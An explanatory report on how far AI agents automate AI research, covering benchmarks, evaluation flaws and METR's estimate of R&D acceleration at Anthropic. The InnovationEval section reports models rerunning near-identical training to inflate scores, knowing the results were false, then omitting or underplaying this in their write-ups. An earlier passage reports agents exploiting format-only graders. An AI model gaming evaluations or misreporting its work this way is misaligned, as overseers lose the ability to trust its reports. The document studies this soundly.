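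An agent can also exploit a weak evaluation without tampering with it. On some benchmarks for self-improving agents, papers had reported gains of 10 to 40 points. Zeng and colleagues searched the improved prompts and skills for the one sentence that seemed most responsible for the gain. Adding only that sentence to the original agent reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. This was often an instruction to write answers in the only format the grader accepted. After the researchers repaired the evaluations, for instance by grading answers on meaning rather than format, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

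A large gain is unlikely to be luck, but it can still come from a flaw in the evaluation. A flaw that affects nearly every test question can produce a bigger improvement than most real ideas. The large gains in AutoSOTA's case studies are easier to trust when they have a clear cause. For example, deleting the faulty line in FR-Spec should speed up the program on any text. For most of the 105 papers, Li and colleagues give only a percentage.

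### Unequal comparisons

A gain can be reported accurately and honestly but still come from an unfair comparison. AutoSOTA's version of the vehicle-routing program was given far more running time than the original, and its protein predictor used an additional model. The most widespread advantage may be tuning. AutoSOTA runs the original method with its released settings, but spends a dozen experiments adjusting the new version to score better on the target measure.

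For the 41 papers where AutoSOTA changed only the settings, the original method could have reached the better score with those settings. In the case studies, AutoSOTA also did some tuning alongside its algorithmic changes. To find out what a new idea contributed, Li and colleagues would have to give the original method the same number of tuning experiments and compare the best version of each.

The study by Zhang and Zhao shows how misleading an unequal comparison can be. Their simple AutoML program, Orcetra, appeared to beat two established competitors, FLAML and AutoGluon. It had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, and by a standard statistical test the odds of such a result by chance were far less than one in a billion. But Orcetra chose its models by their test scores. It also overran its time limit, because it checked the clock only before starting each model and then let the model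 finish. With a limit of 60 seconds, it used a median of 120 seconds, while FLAML used 70 and AutoGluon 62.

Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults, gave each program an equal share of the machine and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each competitor was small enough to be due to chance. They scored the same searches in two ways and found that choosing by test score accounted for 4.8 percentage points of that drop. They attribute most of the rest to unequal computing power.

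That attribution is less certain because the effect of computing power was not measured separately. In an earlier test against FLAML alone, Orcetra won on 78.4% of datasets even though the two programs had nearly equal median running times. The effect of choosing by test score may exceed the 4.8 points in some settings.

The faulty comparison also depended on how busy the machine was, which a table of wins would not show. In a rerun on 131 datasets, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its own score was identical on 117 of them. The machine was busier during the rerun, so the competitors, which stopped closer to the time limit, got less work done.

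Research agents raise the same issue on a larger scale. After 24 hours, the best version of AIRA2 reached an average percentile of 81.5, compared with 72.7 for its strongest competitor, CobraAgent. But AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 GPU-hours as CobraAgent used in a day, it scored 71.7, so its 8.8-point lead disappears at equal GPU-hours. The lead is still a real advantage for someone who has eight GPUs and needs a result within a day.

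### What would a convincing test need?

A convincing test would use data that played no part in the search, repeat the runs with several seeds, give the old and new methods equal computing power and tuning, and have another team rerun the result. Few studies do all of this:

- AutoSOTA exports each improved program with its software environment, which makes an outside rerun easier. Li and colleagues do not report meeting any of the other conditions.
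- FrontierCS 2 keeps its final tests hidden and gives every agent the same five hours, but each agent gets only one attempt per task.
- AIRA2's evaluation has hidden test data and three runs per competition. Its computing power was unequal, and the scores for its competitors come from their own published results.
- *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses held-out tests, reports standard errors and gives all agents in a comparison the same limit on cost or steps. However, its tasks are contests and benchmark problems, not newly published papers.
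- Zeng and colleagues come closest on repetition and outside reruns. They ran methods that other teams had published, such as GEPA, 8 or 16 times each and scored the results on held-out tasks. These methods improve agents, though, and not the machine-learning methods in papers.

Repeating the runs would often be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs needed for each version is about

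N = 2 × (2.8σ / Δ)²

With σ at 0.5%, detecting a 1% gain requires four runs of the original and four of the new version. At half an hour per run, these take about four hours, slightly less than the average AutoSOTA search. Detecting a 0.14% gain, which AutoSOTA reports for two papers, would require 200 runs of each version.

Fresh test data may be harder to find, since many papers use a standard public test set with nothing left over. One solution is to copy Kaggle and hide part of the test set from the agent until the search is over. Even a small hidden part would help show whether agents improve papers on average. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gains, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If errors of that size were independent across 105 papers, the error in the average gain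 would be about 0.6 points.

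## What does frontier AI research require beyond improving a finished paper?

Even a gain that passed all of these checks would be progress on a question that other people had chosen. Before AutoSOTA improved the vehicle-routing program, the program's developers had decided that neural networks were worth trying on this problem, chosen the gap to the best routes as the measure, and picked the test problems. Their program already came within 1% of the best routes. The paper's publication also suggested that the approach was promising, since papers rarely describe approaches that researchers tried and abandoned.

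A company that develops frontier models has to choose its own questions, invent measures for abilities that no benchmark covers, and divide a limited supply of processors among competing projects. It tries most ideas on small models first, so someone has to judge which results will hold on a model that costs far more to train. Someone also has to notice when a result that looks good is wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks in the workflow of such a company and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Improving a finished paper involves only some of these tasks.

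Researchers often call the missing skill "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### InnovationEval

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from a test of the whole research process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can discover a machine-learning method as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The paper the agent has to match introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is a post-training technique, used after a model's initial training on a large body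 of text.

Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would score better than a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. The models had to find the idea, write the code, analyse the experiments and decide when to stop, all without internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the results with the gain in the SDPO paper, which was not in either model's training data. They also tested newer models whose training data probably included it, and gave Fable 5 the paper's full text in a separate run.

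| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after corrections |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Below SDPO's score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score of the models, but below SDPO's |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, gave it up after several bad results, and ended below its score |

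The two figures for Sol differ partly because its method made training much slower. The 15% figure is based on scores after similar running times and excludes gains Sol obtained outside the rules of the task. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

Both original models also inflated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely raise the score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or that other people had invented them.

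Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI R&D. The agents did not find a comparable method, they had trouble carrying one out even when they knew it, and a person would have to check everything they reported.

### Is that a fair test?

InnovationEval compares agents with SDPO, a paper that had already succeeded. Many research projects by capable people produce nothing as good, and nobody uses those projects as benchmarks. Suppose one in ten human teams would match SDPO given the same brief and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Two agents with the same chance of success would both fail 81% of the time (0.9²). The one-in-ten figure is invented, but without an estimate of the real rate, the result can't show how far agents are behind people.

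SDPO is also only one method in one area of machine learning. An agent that fails to improve post-training might do better at preparing data or designing a network. Owen and Bye describe their results as preliminary and plan to expand the test.

Fable 5 still fell short when given the paper's text, which suggests that a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. This fits the low rates of complete reproduction on PaperBenchX, but it also means that InnovationEval does not isolate the ability to innovate. An agent might have thought of something as good as SDPO and abandoned it because of a bug, much as Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO.

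Finally, newer models came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, and they say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is good evidence that Sol and Fable 5 could not be left alone with a project like this, but much weaker evidence about how long that will remain true. The misleading reports are a problem regardless of what human teams would have achieved, because checking them takes the time of the people the agents are supposed to replace.

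### Designing experiments better than experts

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from TasteVal, where the best model was better than human experts at deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight new tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret so no model can learn the solutions.

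The model under test acts as a "Researcher" that describes experiments but cannot write or run the code for them. A second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The Researcher has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 data-centre GPU. The developers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

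Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing time it saves:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs, where the score is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

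Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed to rediscover SDPO, which may explain part of the contrast. The starting points also differ. TasteVal measures progress from a deliberately weak solution, so agents can gain a lot by combining known techniques well, whereas InnovationEval requires them to improve on a strong method.

Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by the kind of idea they used. Fable 5 found many that combined published techniques and some that modified one, but none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined several and 8% modified a component. The lack of new components therefore isn't clear evidence of a limit on what models can do. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little to invent a method, or the tasks may not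 call for one.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Agents in the InnovationEval transcripts understood noise well enough to exploit it, which suggests that ignorance of noise is not the cause. Experts also tended to change one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and seldom cancelled an idea partway through, which wastes processor time if the first runs already show that the idea has failed.

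### Working without a score

TasteVal normally gives the Researcher a validation score after each experiment, but frontier research often has no such score. A company that wants its model to give better advice, for instance, first has to decide what better advice is and how to measure it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated.

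Hiding the test score from the models roughly halved the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, from 1.12 to 0.54. The multiplier of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 4.5 mostly took examples from its own training data, and results on these often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, which is closer to what a careful researcher would do.

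Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a test of 25 machine-learning challenges, where agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell short of the target.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents no score to optimize. They gave them the research questions of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS and not yet public, and had the original papers' authors grade the results. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. For each question, an agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional GPU credit. The original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

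The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments within days without getting stuck on errors, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), which republishes a *Nature* report. The ideas were not the weakest part either. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, and the first paper's highest mark was for originality, at 3 out of 4.

The agents first ran into trouble when interpreting their results. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated artificially, then presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Over dozens of revisions, their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents stopped with more than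 half of their language model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's formatting requirements.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some experts quoted by Huxiu argue that a stricter scaffold would have prevented some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in part by repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and found nearly all the same problems. A stricter scaffold could enforce a page limit or a minimum time for exploration, but it is harder to see how it could help an agent recognize that a dataset is too small to settle the question.

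### What a workshop acceptance shows

An AI-written paper has passed peer review, which seems to contradict these grades. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. The system proposes ideas within a field that a person specifies, discards those too similar to published work, writes and runs the experiments, prepares a manuscript with figures and citations, and reviews the finished paper.

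With the organisers' permission, the developers submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The developers withdrew the successful manuscript, as they had agreed in advance, and the organisers said that they would very probably have accepted it.

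The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each manuscript had had the average chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one of the three would get in was

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

and the expected number was about two. One acceptance is therefore no sign of unusual quality, although three papers are too few to show that the system was worse than average. The developers had also chosen these three from a larger number, filtering the most promising outputs at each stage, but they did not edit the text or the code. Their own reviewers judged that one paper was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. Common faults in the system's output included underdeveloped ideas, code that did not implement the main idea correctly and inaccurate citations.

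Peer review is also a noisy measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Yamada and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all three submissions and using only one venue.

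They also built an automated reviewer, which rates The AI Scientist's papers higher as the underlying models improve. It agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, but it makes different mistakes. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier study. The upward trend is believable, but a reviewer this lenient may make the papers seem closer to acceptance than they are.

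### Will a small gain survive on a large model?

A workshop paper can stop at a result on a small model, but a frontier company has to decide whether to use the idea in a training run it can afford only once or twice a year. A gain at one model size may not carry over to another.

The error of a language model often falls roughly as a power of the computing used to train it. Suppose that an agent finds a recipe that lowers the error by 10% in small experiments, but improves a little more slowly with scale than the old recipe. If N is the size of the final run divided by the size of the experiment, the two errors might be

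old = N^(−0.10)

new = 0.9 × N^(−0.08)

| N | Error of the new recipe compared with the old |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% lower |
| 10 | 5.8% lower |
| 100 | 1.3% lower |
| 1,000 | 3.3% higher |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a real gain can disappear without any mistake in the original experiment. The curves cross at about 194 times the original size. A company can test the recipe at several sizes to see whether its advantage shrinks. An advantage can also grow with size, so a company that keeps only what works on small models may throw away ideas that would have helped a large one.

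Tests at larger scale take much more compute. The benchmark project OpenRSI has published a preview of a task in which agents work on the initial training of language models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, which are still smaller than frontier models. One run takes 18,432 H100 hours, enough for 4,608 experiments at AutoSOTA's limit of four GPU-hours each.

Most public gains by agents come from the low-compute end of this range. For example, Kirgis and colleagues list an automated search by the company Prime Intellect. Its developers say it beat a human baseline for how fast a model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, can be trained. A recipe that is faster at that size is worth testing on a larger model, but researchers still need to run that test. TasteVal has the same limitation, because all of its tasks fit on one GPU.

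Engineers can measure some improvements directly at full scale, without having to predict how a change in learning will affect a model a thousand times larger. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's mathematical operations on a GPU. The company says this and Sol's other work on kernels helped cut the cost of running its models by 20%. A new kernel should produce the same output as the old one in less time, so engineers can check its output and speed on the machines that will use it.

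### The case that small gains are enough

The kernel work supports a more optimistic view of agents. Much of what frontier companies do is search for small, measurable gains like this one, which agents already do well. Ten separate gains of 2.7%, the median for AutoSOTA, would add up to about 31% if all were real, applied to the same measure and did not overlap. A company could have a few experienced people choose the questions and leave the searches to agents. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher's note on having models rebuild an old paper, takes a similar view. Its author has not seen models come up with simple, neat ideas, but thinks this may not matter much for automated research.

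OpenAI has partly adopted this division of labour. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model, after a researcher gave it what the company calls a "fairly under-specified prompt". The researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running. Kirgis and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, this saved researchers several weeks. But the script already existed, and people had already decided which model to train and what it was for.

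Judgement may also improve through the same methods that improved coding. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, which means that much of the recent progress has been in reaching a given score sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. The model began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, much as better human researchers do. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty range includes no improvement. Faraday, the small agent that learned to direct a larger model, shows that developers can train for some of these skills directly.

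This kind of training needs feedback, which is easier to get for some parts of research taste than for others. An agent that designs a small experiment can learn within hours whether it worked. It may take a year to see the value of choosing one research question over another, and the company never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. TasteVal does not measure skill at choosing problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their trend would overstate progress if that skill improves more slowly.

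## How much is AI speeding up research inside the leading companies?

TasteVal and InnovationEval measure what agents can do on projects that outsiders have set up. They can't show whether a company that uses such agents every day produces better models sooner, which also depends on how its researchers use the agents and whether it has the computing power to test the extra ideas. Only the companies have the records needed to measure the effect. After studying Anthropic's records, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly.

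### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

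Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic seems to have progressed as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

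Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this conclusion because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main evidence left unredacted is an index of benchmark scores.

### How an index can measure pace

A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace because its scores stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, the kind of statistical model that Mang and colleagues used to compare agents on FrontierCS 2. A program searches for the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the known results. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If some models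 have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results place the two on the same scale.

The pace of progress is the slope of a line through the models' scores over time, and the acceleration compares two slopes:

acceleration = slope after October 2025 / slope before October 2025

METR's main analysis estimates that the newer trend is 1.9 times as steep as the older one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15 points a year.

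This interval accounts for errors in the models' scores, but not for the choice of models or of scale. Capability has no natural unit, so every index depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If a point near the top of the scale represented only two thirds as much progress as a point lower down, the same scores would imply an acceleration of about 1.3 (1.9 × 2/3). When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark data alone do not rule out either almost no acceleration or a near tripling.

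Saturation adds to the problem. In a simple version of item response theory, a model whose capability matches the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. Going from four units above the benchmark's difficulty to five raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models, the ones that matter most here, the hardest to measure accurately.

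### What else could make progress look faster?

Even a perfect index could mislead if the starting period was unusual. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison.

A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. If an index usually rises by 15 points a year and one new model adds another 14, progress will seem to have doubled that year, although the index may rise by only 15 points the next year. Anthropic's Mythos models look like such a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that, using only the public models, someone could argue for a step at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models weaken this argument because they continue the steeper trend, and including the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data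 quite well, which would mean that Anthropic has sped up, though by clearly less than a factor of two.

The estimated acceleration fell further, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 estimate is too high. Or competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then exaggerate how capable earlier models were, and the 1.4 estimate would be too low for Anthropic.

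Training aimed at benchmarks could also distort the 1.9 figure. If a company starts training more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, its index will rise faster than its models' general ability. AI companies have worked hard to improve their models' coding, so an index that favours coding tasks may rise faster than one with a broader mix.

Based on the records it saw, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. Larger training runs usually produce better models, so a company that began scaling up its runs more quickly could have doubled its pace without any help from AI.

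Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Techniques invented by people can therefore speed up progress, so acceleration alone does not show whether people or AI caused it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its earlier pace, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1 and everything else contributes 0.2, so without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier pace. On this reading, AI makes current progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2), which is less than the headline figure.

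The 80% figure is a subjective estimate for October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributes. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Both could be right, since extra staff and AI assistance arrived in the same period, which makes their effects hard to separate.

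According to METR, AI is mostly helping people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life" that such contributions may come soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The details of that analysis are redacted.

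### What outsiders have to take on trust

METR published a table of the evidence it saw but could not describe. This evidence includes important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated this argument after publication. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

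The hidden evidence was important to METR, so it might make the case for a doubled pace much stronger. But METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An outside expert who saw the same material could reasonably reach a different estimate.

METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. These facts give little reason to think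 that METR inflated its estimate, but they do show how much the company controls what an outside evaluator can examine and publish.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic had given a lower figure in August 2026, when it stated in its Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating than before, partly because its models had become too capable for the best tests it used to rule out dangerous abilities.

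The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was an acceleration of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

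Anthropic's August figure and METR's November estimate measure slightly different things. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the current pace with an earlier one. By the arithmetic above, Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast as before and still truthfully put AI's contribution below a factor of two. This doesn't fully excuse the public wording, since readers could not have known that the company's own estimate was so close to a factor of two.

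The factor of two matters because Anthropic has tied a threshold to it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions:

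1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

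The first condition is stricter than METR's headline comparison. METR used the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, which may include a slow stretch, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate from the earlier period. If that rate was 20% above the average, a pace of 2 on METR's scale would be only 1.67 on the policy's. The second condition is looser, since it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation. An estimate of 80% would probably satisfy it, though a strict reader might require a doubling caused by AI alone. Anthropic could therefore reasonably doubt that it has crossed the threshold, but the disagreement is now over a few tenths in an estimate that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

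Its earlier figures had been rising too. Mowshowitz recalls an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documents released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published, and one of about 1.7 in those for a later Haiku model. Part of this rise comes from adding newer models to the calculation, so research did not necessarily speed up by that much within a few weeks.

### Why staff estimates are so much higher

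In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treats it as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain at work and a doubled pace of progress can both be true, because researchers who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the processors to run it, and many of the extra experiments will turn out to be useless. Economists of AI research therefore distinguish the pace of progress from the labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they do with AI. Cotra calculates that a doubled pace might need an uplift of around 10, which is close to the staff's answer. This agreement only weakly supports the polls, because the calculation depends on uncertain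 assumptions and people often misjudge their own speed.

METR had run into this problem in a 2025 trial that randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers believed that the tools had made them faster. Their self-estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable. Random assignment makes this hard to explain away, since the same people worked on similar tasks under both conditions.

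The trial used tools from the first half of 2025 and developers who already knew their code well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026. People may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, even if it no longer slows them down. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, which is a reason for caution about any measure of progress that relies on automatic grading.

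In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with more developers and newer tools to update the result, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who took part held back some of the tasks that AI would have helped with most. One told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes the average benefit of AI look smaller than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. When developers ran several agents at once, METR could not reliably measure the time they spent on a task.

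The best method for checking self-reports has become harder to use as the reported gains have grown. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median reported increase was a factor of 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for the value of respondents' work, depending on the question. A person can finish a task three times as fast without producing three times as much value, for instance if the task was hardly worth doing before AI made it quick. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other groups, which is one reason METR doubts the gains are as large as reported.

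Depending on how the question is worded, a researcher who is asked about productivity might report the amount of code produced, the time saved on coding, or how much faster the whole project moves. After Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain in April 2026, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked the company to define exactly what the estimate measured and to state whether its leaders believed it. Redwood Research also proposed that an outside group interview the staff.

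Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models posed a very low risk of automating R&D. In a review completed in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, its framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument covered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. By November, this had become METR's main finding about the company.

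Counts of output avoid the problem of perception, but they can still overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a note, METR uses the same figure to argue that the uplift to Anthropic's researchers is plausibly above a factor of 2, a much more modest claim than 8 or 12.

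### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

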